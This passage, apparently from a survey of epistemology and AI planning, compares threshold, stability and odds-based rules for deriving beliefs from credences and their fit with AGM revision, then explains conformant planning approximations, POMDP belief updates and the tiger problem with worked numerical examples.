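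The threshold rule agrees with this result if we choose the threshold carefully. Any threshold above 0.65 and up to 0.80 gives exactly the belief that the lamp is on and its consequences. A threshold of 0.85 fails because the robot would believe "not off-open" (0.92) and "not off-shut" (0.88) but not their conjunction (0.80). Between 0.88 and 0.92 the rule works again, with "not off-open" as the strongest belief. Leitgeb proved in general that an agent's beliefs satisfy the stability condition exactly when its credences obey the laws of probability, its beliefs are closed and consistent, and the threshold rule holds for some threshold. The drawback is that no one can fix the threshold before seeing the distribution.

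Stable sets are always nested, so they can serve as Grove's spheres. If the robot learns that the lamp is off, the smallest stable set compatible with this information has three worlds, and the robot concludes that the door is shut. This kind of revision satisfies the AGM postulates.

But the theory has the awkward consequence that considering an irrelevant fact can remove a belief. Suppose the worlds also specify whether a fair coin in another building landed heads. Each of the four worlds splits into two, with half the credence each. The least probable worlds with the lamp on now have 0.175 each, less than the 0.20 for the lamp being off, so the belief that the lamp is on is no longer stable. No set smaller than all eight worlds is stable, so the robot believes nothing but tautologies, even though its credences about the lamp haven't changed. A defender can say that what an agent believes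 depends on the question it is considering, but it is hard to see why a question about a distant coin should matter to a belief about a lamp.

### Why AGM cannot keep step with conditioning

Lin and Kelly ask that the rule for deriving beliefs from credences "track" conditioning, which neither the threshold rule nor stability ensures. An agent that learns E can derive beliefs from its existing credences and then revise those beliefs by E, or it can condition its credences on E and then derive beliefs. The rule tracks conditioning if both routes always lead to the same beliefs. An agent with such a rule could reason with its beliefs and a method for revising them, without consulting its credences again, and still reach the beliefs that conditioning would have produced.

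Stability does not achieve this if the robot always takes the smallest stable set. Suppose it learns that the lamp is on, which it already believes, so revision leaves its beliefs unchanged. Conditioning, however, raises the probability of on-shut to 0.5625 and that of on-open only to 0.4375. On-shut is now stable by itself, so if the robot derives its beliefs afresh from its new credences, it also believes that the door is shut. Lin and Kelly note that under Leitgeb's approach, conditioning first gives every belief that revision gives, and sometimes more, so the match holds in one direction.

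Their main theorem is that no reasonable rule can do better within AGM when a question has at least three possible answers. A reasonable rule, in their sense, never yields contradictory beliefs. It sometimes accepts a single answer short of certainty and sometimes accepts only "one of these two", and it does each across a whole region of distributions, not just at isolated points. If it accepts an answer, it still accepts it when probability shifts to that answer from all the others in proportion to their probabilities. No such rule both tracks conditioning and satisfies Inclusion and Vacuity, the postulates that require an AGM agent to respond to compatible news by simply adding it to its beliefs.

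To see how the conflict arises, suppose that at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. The agent's credences are 0.45 that Nogot owns one, 0.41 that Havit does and 0.14 that neither does. When two answers remain, the agent picks one only if the odds in its favor are above 3 to 1.

1. If it learned that Havit has no Ford, the odds of Nogot to nobody would be about 3.2 to 1, so it would believe that Nogot has one. By Inclusion, this must follow from its present beliefs and the news. Its present beliefs therefore already exclude "nobody".
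2. If it learned that Nogot has no Ford, the odds of Havit to nobody would be about 2.9 to 1, so it would remain undecided. If its present beliefs were compatible with this news, Vacuity would make it keep excluding "nobody" and conclude that Havit has the Ford. So they are incompatible with it, and the agent already believes that Nogot has the Ford.
3. Now it learns only that one of the two friends has a Ford. By Vacuity it must go on believing that it is Nogot. But the odds of Nogot to Havit are 1.1 to 1, far short of the 3 to 1 that the rule requires.

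The general proof shows that repeating this argument for every pair of answers leaves almost no distributions at which the agent can be undecided.

Lin and Kelly give up Vacuity, and they have an independent reason to. Suppose the credences are instead 0.60 for Nogot, 0.22 for Havit and 0.18 for nobody, perhaps because Nogot has shown the agent some car keys. The agent believes that somebody has a Ford, mainly because of Nogot. When it learns that Nogot was pretending, its credences become 0.55 for Havit and 0.45 for nobody, and it seems right for it to stop believing that somebody has a Ford. The news is compatible with the old belief but removes most of its support, as in Pollock and Gillies's case of the red lamps.

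### Believing by odds

Their own rule compares answers in pairs. Answer H counts as more plausible than answer H′ if P(H)/P(H′) is above a fixed number, say 3. The agent rules out an answer if any other is more plausible, and believes that one of the remaining answers is true. Levi had described such a rule earlier but rejected it because it lacked a justification in decision theory. With a threshold of 3, the rule doesn't rank two answers whose odds are closer than 3 to 1, so the result resembles Booth and Varzinczak's overlapping ranges more than an ordinary plausibility order.

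The odds rule excludes off-shut, at odds of 0.45 to 0.12, and also off-open, so the robot believes that the lamp is on, as it does under stability theory. Suppose it then learns that on-shut is not the actual world. Under stability theory, it still believes that the lamp is on and concludes that the door is open. Under the odds rule, it gives up its belief about the lamp, because on-open is only 2.9 times as probable as off-shut, which is not enough to exclude off-shut.

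The rule tracks conditioning because conditioning preserves the odds between the answers that remain. To revise, the agent removes the answers that the news excludes and keeps the ranking of the rest, which is the same ranking it would get by conditioning first and then ranking the answers. Three answers allow only nineteen rankings but infinitely many probability distributions. So a very coarse belief state is enough to match conditioning on any news that excludes answers, though a belief set alone is not.

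But Shear and Fitelson observe that the rule allows an agent to believe a proposition in which it has arbitrarily low credence. Suppose the agent assigns a 1 percent probability to one suspect being guilty and 0.3 percent to each of 330 others. The odds of the first suspect to each of the others exceed 3 to 1, so the agent believes the first one did it, although it is 99 percent confident that someone else did.

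The rule also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Adding the distant coin causes no trouble, because halving the probability of every world leaves the odds between them unchanged. But suppose that the lamp, when on, shines in one of four equally likely colors, and the robot's worlds include the color. Each world with the lamp on splits into four, and the most probable of these new worlds have a credence of 0.1125. The most probable world overall is now off-shut, at 0.12, and the robot can't rule out anything. Lin and Kelly accept that belief is relative to a question, but many people will still find it odd that a robot could believe the lamp is on until someone asks about its color.

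Nor does the ranking suffice when the news is itself uncertain. Richard Jeffrey's rule covers such cases. If a report changes the probability of a proposition from P(A) to α, the agent multiplies every world in which A is true by α/P(A), and scales the other worlds so that they add up to 1 − α. Ma, Liu and Benferhat (2015), in *A Belief Revision Framework for Revising Epistemic States with Partial Epistemic States*, give an example about a researcher who may have booked the conference hotel and may have a biometric passport. A remark by the laboratory's director lowers the probability of the hotel booking from 0.6 to 0.3:

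| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| hotel, passport | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| hotel, no passport | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| no hotel, passport | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| no hotel, no passport | 0.1 | 0.175 |

The odds between the first two possibilities stay at 2 to 1, but the odds between the first and third, which were 4 to 3 in favor of the hotel, are now more than 2 to 1 against it. An agent that had kept only a ranking could not work out how the possibilities should rank after this report, because that depends on the exact probabilities it discarded.

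### The golden threshold

Shear and Fitelson compare the plain threshold rule with AGM. Their agent conditions on the news and then applies the same threshold as before. This method always satisfies Success, Inclusion and Extensionality. It can violate Closure and Consistency, as the lottery shows. It can also violate Vacuity, even when the agent's beliefs are closed and consistent both before and after.

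Their example is an urn with four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. An agent with a threshold of 0.85 is about to draw one object. It believes that the object is black or a circle, since this is true of nine of the ten, and this is its only nontrivial belief. Then it learns that the object is red. This is consistent with its belief, so AGM requires it to keep the belief and conclude that the object is a circle. But only two of the three red objects are circles, so the belief's probability falls to two thirds, below the threshold, and the agent gives it up.

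This can happen only if the threshold is above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. To see why, suppose an agent with closed and consistent beliefs believes X, learns a compatible proposition E, and then stops believing X.

1. E is compatible with its beliefs, so it cannot believe that X and E are not both true. The credence of that is 1 − P(X ∧ E), so 1 − P(X ∧ E) < t.
2. It did not already believe E. Otherwise it would have believed X ∧ E, and conditioning on E would have left X above the threshold. So P(E) < t.
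3. It loses X, so P(X ∧ E)/P(E) < t. With step 2, this gives P(X ∧ E) < t².
4. Steps 1 and 3 put P(X ∧ E) between 1 − t and t². This is possible only if t² + t > 1, which means that t is above 0.618.

At or below that threshold, an agent satisfies the six basic AGM postulates if its beliefs are closed and consistent before and after each piece of news. Beliefs that meet this condition before the news can fail it afterwards. For example, an agent with a threshold of 0.6 has closed beliefs if it gives one suspect a 0.7 probability of being guilty and three others 0.1 each. If it then learns that the first suspect is innocent, the probability for each of the others rises to 1/3, as in a three-ticket lottery. The agent now believes that each of them is innocent and also that one of them is guilty.

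If beliefs need not be closed, the same number, 0.618, is a lower limit on the threshold. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in X, 0.6 in E and only 0.2 in both together. With a threshold of 0.6, it believes X and E. But if it then learns E, its credence in ¬X rises to 2/3, so it believes ¬X. With a threshold above 0.618, learning something the agent already believes can never reverse another belief in this way. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) treats AGM and the threshold theory as two extremes and defends an account between them.

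Shear and Fitelson take their result to mean that AGM is the riskier policy. If a true belief gains r points for accuracy and a false one loses w, then believing X has a positive expected score when X's probability is above w/(r + w). A threshold of 0.9 fits an agent for whom a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good. Threshold revision is guaranteed to agree with AGM only when w is at most 1.618 times r. AGM's defenders need not accept that scoring rule, and many intend the theory only for beliefs held with certainty. With a threshold of 1, the two methods agree for all news with positive probability.

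*Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) concludes that the parallel between the two kinds of revision holds more widely. Conditioning, it argues, is the probabilistic counterpart of belief revision, while "imaging", which moves the probability of each excluded world to the nearest remaining one, is the counterpart of updating beliefs about a changing world.

### A belief that either answer destroys

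All the theories so far keep a principle that Pearson (2025), in *Belief revision revised*, calls Anticipation. It says that if you would not be justified in believing p after learning e, and would not be after learning not-e, then you are not justified in believing p now. The principle sounds safe, since you could work out in advance that you will lose the belief whichever you learn.

In a coin-flip counterexample from Pearson's 2024 thesis, *Belief is Messy*, someone justifiably believes that a coin will not land the same way on every flip of a series, but must abandon the belief after the first flip, whichever way it lands. The example relies on the idea that we may rule out a possibility just when it is improbable enough. Suppose an agent considers the possible numbers of heads in ten flips and rules out any number with a probability below 1 in 1,000. At the start, ten heads and ten tails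 each have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the agent rules out both. If the first flip is heads, the probability of ten heads doubles to 1 in 512, and the agent can no longer rule it out. The same happens with ten tails if the first flip is tails.

The probability that the flips will not all match is 511/512 both before and after the first flip. The agent loses this belief even though its credence in it stays the same, so no threshold on that credence can reproduce the effect.

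Whether this is a discovery about belief or a fault in the theory depends on what counts as a possibility. Each sequence of ten flips has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so an agent that considered sequences one by one would rule them all out, including the one that will occur. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith asks what we may believe about 100 fair coins that are about to be flipped and finds no obvious answer. In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow replace improbability with abnormality. Their agent rules out a possibility if it is sufficiently less normal than another that the evidence leaves open. They too conclude that the logic of rational revision is much weaker than most theorists suppose.

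### The same belief at 0.92 and 0.99

Any rule that derives beliefs from a probability distribution gives the same beliefs to some agents with different credences, and that difference can affect what they conclude next. Pearson's thesis discusses a case that goes back to Robert Stalnaker. You believe, on separate grounds, that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. Then you learn that all three came from the same country. You could conclude that they were all French, since that means giving up only one belief, or you could suspend judgment. Most theories allow only one of these responses, but Pearson thinks both are permissible.

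Credences can favor either France or Italy. If they are 0.9 for each composer and only the two countries are in question, "all French" starts at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 and "all Italian" at 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the odds are 9 to 1 for France. If your credence about Verdi is 0.99 instead, the figures are 0.0081 and 0.0099, and Italy is slightly more likely. With a threshold of 0.9, you have the same three beliefs in both cases.

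Action makes the loss easier to measure. Two agents have credences of 0.92 and 0.99 that the door is shut. With a threshold of 0.9, both believe it. Leaving with the door open would cost 100, and going back to check, which removes the risk, costs 5:

| Credence that the door is shut | Expected cost without checking | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.08 × 100 = 8 | 5 | check |
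| 0.99 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 5 | don't check |

An agent that had only the belief "the door is shut" would see no reason to check in either case. A plausibility order would not help, since both agents rank "shut" above "open".

Raising the threshold for belief to 0.95 would give the right answer here, because checking is worthwhile exactly when the credence is below 1 − 5/100. But this cutoff depends on the stakes: it is 0.995 if the loss from an open door is 1,000, and 0.75 if the loss is 20. No fixed threshold suits every decision, and a threshold that varied with the stakes would make the agent stop believing that the door is shut just because someone had left a valuable painting in the room.

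### What a single probability hides

Credences can conceal differences too. Suppose one agent knows that a coin is fair, and another knows it has some bias but has no idea which. Both have a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will be heads. After ten heads in a row, the first agent's credence is still 0.5. If the second began by treating every bias as equally likely, its credence is now 11/12, or about 0.92.

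This shows only that a credence about one toss is not the whole belief state. A distribution over the possible biases as well as the tosses captures the difference. A harder case is a third agent that knows the coin came from a machine that produces every bias equally often. It has the same distribution over biases and tosses as the second agent, but it has evidence for that distribution, while the second adopted it only because it needed a starting point.

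One response is to represent the second agent by a set of distributions, so that it has a range of credences in heads instead of a single number. Ma and colleagues point out that if two possibilities together have a probability of 0.8, it doesn't follow that each has 0.4, because many distributions fit that information. When the agent learns something new, it conditions every distribution in the set. It can believe a proposition if the proposition's probability is above the threshold in every distribution.

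The main objection to this approach is dilation, in which new information turns a precise credence into a wide range. Suppose someone tosses a coin that the robot knows to be fair, and the robot has no evidence about the lamp. Its set contains, for every x between 0 and 1, a distribution in which the lamp is on with probability x, independently of the coin. Each distribution gives heads a probability of 0.5. Then a reliable informant who has seen both the coin and the lamp reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the lamp is on.

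Each distribution gave this report a probability of 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5. Given the report, heads has probability 0.5x/0.5 = x. The robot's credence in heads was exactly 0.5 before the report and now covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If the informant had said that the coin and the lamp do not match, heads would have probability 1 − x, which covers the same range. The robot could therefore foresee that either report would make its credence in heads imprecise, much as in Pearson's coin case. It might even do better to bet on the coin without hearing the report first.

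Defenders of sets reply that the report ties the coin to a lamp the robot knows nothing about. Once the robot learns that heads and "the lamp is on" are either both true or both false, it must have the same attitude to both, so its ignorance about the lamp extends to the coin. Critics answer that the knowledge that the coin is fair should take priority, so both should get probability 0.5. The two sides disagree about whether 0.5 is an acceptable response to having no evidence, and dilation doesn't seem to me to be a decisive refutation of sets.

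Sets of distributions also make decisions harder. If an agent's credence that the door is shut ranges from 0.92 to 0.99, checking the door may be the better choice under some of its distributions but not others. The agent then needs a further rule, such as minimizing the worst-case expected loss, and different rules can lead to different choices.

### Could an agent do without plain belief?

Jeffrey thought that it could. He held that credences and preferences together explain everything that beliefs were supposed to explain, and do it better. The door example supports him, since both agents' credences gave the right choice and their shared belief did not. The preface supports him as well. Someone who treats twenty independent premises as true because each has a probability of 0.99 may reach a conclusion with a probability of only 0.82, and the list of beliefs does not show this drop.

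One argument for plain belief is that people reason from premises, consider cases and draw conclusions without attaching a number to each step. A full distribution over n facts would also need 2^n − 1 numbers. Lin and Kelly see reasoning directly with propositions as one of the most plausible motives for having beliefs at all. A second argument comes from assertion. Someone who says "the door is shut" makes a claim that others can rely on or dispute, and high credence alone doesn't seem to justify doing so. For example, it would be odd to tell someone before a lottery draw that their one ticket in a million will lose, even though it almost certainly will.

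The lottery example is a stronger objection to the threshold rule than to Jeffrey's view, since he can say that assertion follows social conventions that require more than a high probability. The argument from reasoning is stronger, but it works only if the agent can reason without the probabilities. The agent can't do this under the threshold rule, because in the first riddle it has to drop a conclusion on learning something that the conclusion implies. Lin and Kelly call such beliefs mere shadows of the underlying probabilities. Under their own rule, the agent can reason without probabilities if it keeps a ranking of the answers, sticks to one question and receives only information it can take as certain.

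Shear and Fitelson remain neutral on whether beliefs reduce to credences, though they lean toward accepting both as real and independent. A designer can use both. An agent can do most of its reasoning with plain beliefs and keep credences for the propositions on which high-stakes decisions depend, so that it can judge when checking a door is worth five units.

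## Planning with sets of states, lists of known facts and probabilities

In belief revision, the world stays the same while the agent's information changes. A planner chooses actions that change the world, so it has to work out in advance what it will know after each one. Planning papers call a world a state.

In conformant planning, the agent looks for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal from every possible starting world, without observing anything as it acts. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) describes the most common approach as finding a path through possibility sets. Each action leads from one set to another, and the plan succeeds if the goal holds in every world in the final set.

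Suppose each action has exactly one outcome in each world, and write Res(a, s) for the result of doing a in world s. If the possibility set is Σ before the action, it is {Res(a, s) : s ∈ Σ} afterwards. This set can be smaller than Σ even though the agent has observed nothing, because an action can have the same result in different worlds. For example, a robot might be anywhere on a five-by-five grid where moving into a wall has no effect. Four moves west put it in the westernmost column, which reduces the 25 possible positions to five. Four moves south then put it in the southwest corner, and from there it can walk to the center.

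An observation removes worlds without changing any. If the agent checks whether a fact f is true, it keeps the worlds that agree with the actual world about f. *Formalizing sensing actions* (Son and Baral, 2001) gives an example in which the agent needs to observe. Pushing a security door opens it if it is unlocked but jams it permanently if it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked door and unlocks a locked one. An agent that doesn't know whether the door is locked still doesn't know after flipping the lock. If it pushes, the door is open in one world and jammed in the other. No fixed sequence of these actions is guaranteed to open the door, but if the agent checks the lock first, only one world remains, and it knows whether to flip the lock before pushing.

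### A list of known facts

Son and Baral's 0-approximation replaces the possibility set with a list that marks each fact as true, false or unknown. A fact counts as unknown unless the agent can establish its value.

| Facts | Worlds | Lists | Non-empty sets of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 255 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 4,294,967,295 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

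With n facts, there are 3^n lists and 2^(2^n) − 1 non-empty sets. (Son and Baral give the larger figure 2^(2^n + n) because they count each set together with the actual world.) With two facts, the six sets that no list can express are those for "exactly one of p and q", "both or neither", and the four statements such as "p or q" that exclude a single world. When there are finitely many facts, possibility sets correspond one to one with closed sets of sentences. A list summarizes such a closed set by keeping the basic facts and their negations and dropping every "or" that does not follow from them.

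The agent updates the list using the rules for the action it takes. It marks a fact as true if some rule makes it true and the agent knows that the rule's conditions hold. A fact already marked true stays that way only if the agent knows that no rule will make it false. The agent updates false facts in the same way and marks everything else as unknown.

Suppose a courier has left a parcel at either the front door or the back door. Let p now mean that the parcel is at the front door, and g that the robot has the parcel. Action a, going to the front door, achieves g if p is true, and action b, going to the back door, achieves g if p is false. The robot doesn't have the parcel yet and doesn't know whether p is true.

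| | Possible worlds | List |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | p and not g; not p and not g | p unknown, g false |
| After a | p and g; not p and not g | p unknown, g unknown |
| After a, then b | p and g; not p and g | p unknown, g unknown |

After both trips the robot has the parcel in every possible world, but the list still marks g as unknown. After the first trip, the set shows that the robot has the parcel if and only if the courier left it at the front. The list can't express this link, so when the robot goes to the back door, the list still allows the impossible case where the parcel was at the front and the robot failed to get it.

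A planner that uses the list will therefore reject a plan that works. If the robot can find out where the parcel is before setting off, the planner can still succeed by adding that observation, but the robot will spend unnecessary time making it. If the robot can't find out, the planner will find no plan.

The missing link also matters when the robot learns something. Suppose it notices after the first trip that it has the parcel. It can conclude that the courier left the parcel at the front if it uses the set, but it learns only g if it uses the list. Inferring an earlier condition from a later result is called postdiction, and *h-approximation* (2013) supports it by keeping a history of the agent's actions and observations.

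Son and Baral also propose approximations that reason by cases. The 1-approximation applies one action to every way of filling in the unknown facts, then reduces the results to a list of known facts. This is enough when a single action achieves a result whether or not some condition holds, but it fails for the parcel because the link is lost between the two trips. Their ω-approximation follows each case through a whole run of actions, so it shows that the robot has the parcel. But it goes back to a list whenever the agent makes an observation, and can lose a link then.

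For example, suppose p is true at the start, action a makes p false if r is true, and action c makes p true if r is true. If the agent does a, checks whether r is true and then does c, p is true at the end whether or not r is true. But the ω-approximation records both p and r as unknown after a. If the agent then observes that r is false, it can no longer work out that a did not change p.

### Why planners accept the cheaper list

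The number of steps needed to update the plain list is roughly proportional to the number of known facts times the number of rules. Son and Baral estimate that the approximations that reason by cases take 2^u times as many steps, where u is the number of unknown facts. With twenty unknown facts, that is over a million times as many.

The list also makes planning itself computationally easier. Tu, Son and Baral, in *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws*, compare the two encodings for plans of moderate length. With the list, finding a plan is NP-complete, which means roughly that a plan may be hard to find but is easy to check. With sets of worlds, it is Σ₂P-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder, because even checking a proposed plan can involve testing it from exponentially many starting worlds. Planning with complete information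 is also NP-complete, so by this measure the list removes the extra difficulty of not knowing the starting world.

An agent using the list never accepts a plan that could fail, because anything listed as true holds in every possible world. The only risk is that the agent will miss plans that would work. Tu and colleagues report that this is "not really an issue" with the benchmark problems in the literature. That is good evidence about those benchmarks, but the parcel example shows that a problem can easily require information the list leaves out.

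Adding facts to the agent's language can help. Palacios and Geffner discuss the design of a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons and swaps that must put any input in order. The plain list of known facts isn't enough if the basic facts are whether each entry is high or low, but it is enough if they are which of two entries is smaller. These new facts directly record some of the relations that a list of separate values would lose. In this version, a planner using the list can solve problems with up to 20 entries, while two planners that search through possibility sets could handle no more than three.

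### Restoring only the links that matter

Palacios and Geffner's own method keeps the list but adds facts that depend on what was true at the start. In the parcel example, these are "if p was true at the start, g is true now" and "if p was false at the start, g is true now". The first becomes true after the trip to the front door, and the second after the trip to the back door. Since p was either true or false at the start, the planner can then combine them and mark g as known. Palacios and Geffner call the starting assumptions tags and the final step a merge.

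The method translates the problem into an ordinary planning problem, in which actions can change the conditional facts like any other facts. A standard planner can then solve it without any special handling of uncertainty.

Using a separate tag for every possible starting world never misses a plan, but the number of tags can be very large. On one benchmark with about a million starting worlds, the translation ran out of memory. The translation does well on problems with few starting worlds but long plans. For a robot that might start in any of four corners of a large grid, it found a plan of 3,652 moves in under ten minutes, while two competing planners failed to find one in two hours.

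Usually far fewer tags are enough. Suppose at least one of the facts x₁ to x₂₀ is true, and each fact has an action that achieves the goal if that fact is true. There are 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 possible starting worlds, but 20 tags suffice, one for each fact. A plan that works in the 20 worlds where only one of the facts is true also works in all the others, because making more of these facts true can't stop any of the actions from achieving the goal.

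The number of tags depends on what Palacios and Geffner call the problem's width, which measures how many separate uncertainties the planner must consider together for any one goal or precondition. The translation grows exponentially with the width, but for a fixed width it grows polynomially with the rest of the problem. If none of the initial uncertainty is relevant to what the agent needs, the width is 0 and the plain list is guaranteed to be enough. The parcel problem has width 1.

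Ten of the fifteen benchmark families analyzed have width 1, regardless of problem size. In others, the method reduces the work little or not at all. When a robot must collect several objects from unknown places and can hold only one at a time, the width equals the number of objects, because the position of each affects whether the robot's hand is free for the next. In the original sorting problem, every unknown fact interacts with every other. T0, a planner that uses the method, won the conformant category of the 2006 International Planning Competition.

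The conditional facts restore some of the information lost when the set of possible worlds is reduced to a list of known facts. They don't record which worlds are more plausible, so they don't help an agent that must act when no plan is safe in every world.

### Adding probabilities

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra raise a further objection to lists. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that an agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock may sensibly try it before looking it up. Neither "known" nor "unknown" describes such an agent well. They use a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent never sees the world directly but receives observations that depend on it. The model specifies three things:

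- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a leads from world s to world s′
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to world s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for doing a in world s

The agent's belief state b gives each world a probability. Suppose the agent does a and observes o. By Bayes' theorem, its new probability for s′ is

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b).

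The observation depends only on the action and the new world, so the first factor is O(s′, a, o). The second adds up all the ways of reaching s′, so it is the sum over s of T(s, a, s′) · b(s). The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The rule is therefore

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. The agent recognizes the goal, square 3, when it gets there, but the other squares look the same. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and a move into the end of the corridor has no effect. The agent starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability and tries to move east:

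| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After the move, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After another move, again no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent is now 74 percent confident that it has been pushing against the east wall and should turn around. Its possibility set contains squares 1, 2 and 4, as it did at the start. An agent that kept only that set would have no record of the evidence from its two moves.

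### The tiger problem

The best-known example from the same paper has two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward. The agent receives a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door and a reward of 10 for opening the other. It can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed at random behind one of the two.

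Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side and hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the agent only has to take account of the sound:

b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

If x is the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10x − 100(1 − x) = 110x − 100.

| Sounds so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
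|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |

If the agent has only one action left, it should open the right door when x is above 0.9, because the expected reward of opening it, 110x − 100, is then greater than the −1 for listening. Hearing the tiger once doesn't raise x that far, so a single sound has no value to an agent with only one decision left.

With three actions left, the agent does better to listen twice before deciding whether to open a door. If both sounds come from the same side, it opens the opposite door. Otherwise it listens again, which is then its best option. The sounds agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The expected total is −2 + 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1, or about 2.7, compared with −45 for opening a door at once. An agent that judged each observation only by its effect on the next choice would see no benefit in the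 first sound, so it would never listen for the second.

The value of information is the improvement in expected reward from choosing after an observation instead of before it. In this model it is never negative, provided that observing does not itself reduce the reward. For any fixed plan, expected reward is a weighted average over worlds, so it is a linear function of the belief state b. With the best plan for each b, expected reward is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Before an observation, the agent's possible new belief states average out to its current one, just as 0.85 and 0.15 average out to 0.5. Because the function is convex, its average value over the new belief states is at least its value at the current one.

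A POMDP has no separate category of actions for gathering information. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a robot that moves forward and crashes has learned that it is in a dead end. The planner weighs an action's effects, any penalty for taking it and what the agent learns from it in the same calculation.

### Acting on the set, or on the best guess

An agent that keeps only its possibility set can't solve the tiger problem. Either sound can occur with the tiger on either side, so both worlds remain possible however long the agent listens. If it takes only actions that are safe in every possible world, it will listen forever and receive a reward of −1 each time.

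An agent that keeps only the most likely world has the opposite problem. If it treats its guess as certain, it sees a penalty for listening and no benefit, so it opens a door immediately. Its expected loss is 45, or 6.5 if it has already heard one sound. As in the example of going back to check the door, a plausibility order doesn't help.

Under the threshold rule set at 0.9, the agent would believe that the tiger is on the left exactly when it should open the right door on its last action. But with four actions left, the cutoff for opening the door rises to about 0.93, because the agent still has time to gather more evidence and act on it.

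Acting on the best guess is still common in robotics. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, describe a kitchen robot that uses a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, to check whether each shelf is clear. The model gives a probability of 0.60 for the top shelf and 0.95 for the bottom one. The usual procedure turns both into "yes", so the robot may put the milk on the top shelf and knock down a jar it couldn't see.

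They propose keeping the smallest set of worlds whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. If we treat the two shelves as independent, the probabilities are:

| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 0.57 |
| not clear | clear | 0.38 |
| clear | not clear | 0.03 |
| not clear | not clear | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the robot keeps the first two worlds. The bottom shelf is clear in both, so a conformant planner will put the milk there. To avoid listing every world, the algorithm starts with the most likely one and changes one fact at a time, always taking the most probable world it has not yet examined. It discards worlds that break the task's rules, such as those where one carton is in two places. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) also takes the most likely worlds in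 order and looks for a plan that reaches the goal with high probability.

This method avoids the lottery paradox, because the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it keeps, and those beliefs are consistent and closed. It also works for the last action in the tiger problem, where a threshold of 0.9 keeps both worlds when the more likely one has probability 0.85, but only that one when its probability is 0.97. But the threshold doesn't depend on what happens in the discarded worlds, so the planner will ignore a disaster in an unlikely one. If the vision model is overconfident, the chance that the set contains the actual world may also be below the threshold, even when the model's estimate is above it.

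### Why the agent can forget its history

In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard "left, right, left" has the same belief state as one that has heard only "left". Both assign a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and they should act alike if they have the same number of actions remaining.

This holds in every POMDP. The update rule uses only the old belief state, the action and the observation, so if two histories lead to the same b, the same later actions and observations lead to the same belief states. The expected reward for an action, Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), also depends only on b. Knowing which history produced b therefore can't help the agent predict anything or earn more reward. Statisticians call a summary like b a sufficient statistic. Here b plays the same role as a belief state in repeated revision.

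The result assumes that the model is correct. If the agent doesn't know how reliable its hearing is, it needs a joint distribution over position and reliability, as with the coin of unknown bias. This is because "left, right, left" is evidence of poor hearing and a single "left" is not.

Planning with a belief state can still take a great deal of computation, because the agent must choose an action for each of infinitely many distributions. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports that finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case. Practical programs approximate the best policy, for example by considering only a sample of the belief states the agent is likely to reach.

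The agent also does not always need the whole distribution. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) points out that a summary adequate for planning need not be unique or as small as possible. The complete history is adequate, and sometimes a summary much smaller than the distribution is too. In the tiger problem with no fixed end, the best policy is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead of the other. The agent needs to remember only the difference between the two counts, which has five possible values, from -2 to 2. If the accuracy of listening falls from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rises to five and the difference has eleven possible values.

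### Compressing what does not affect decisions

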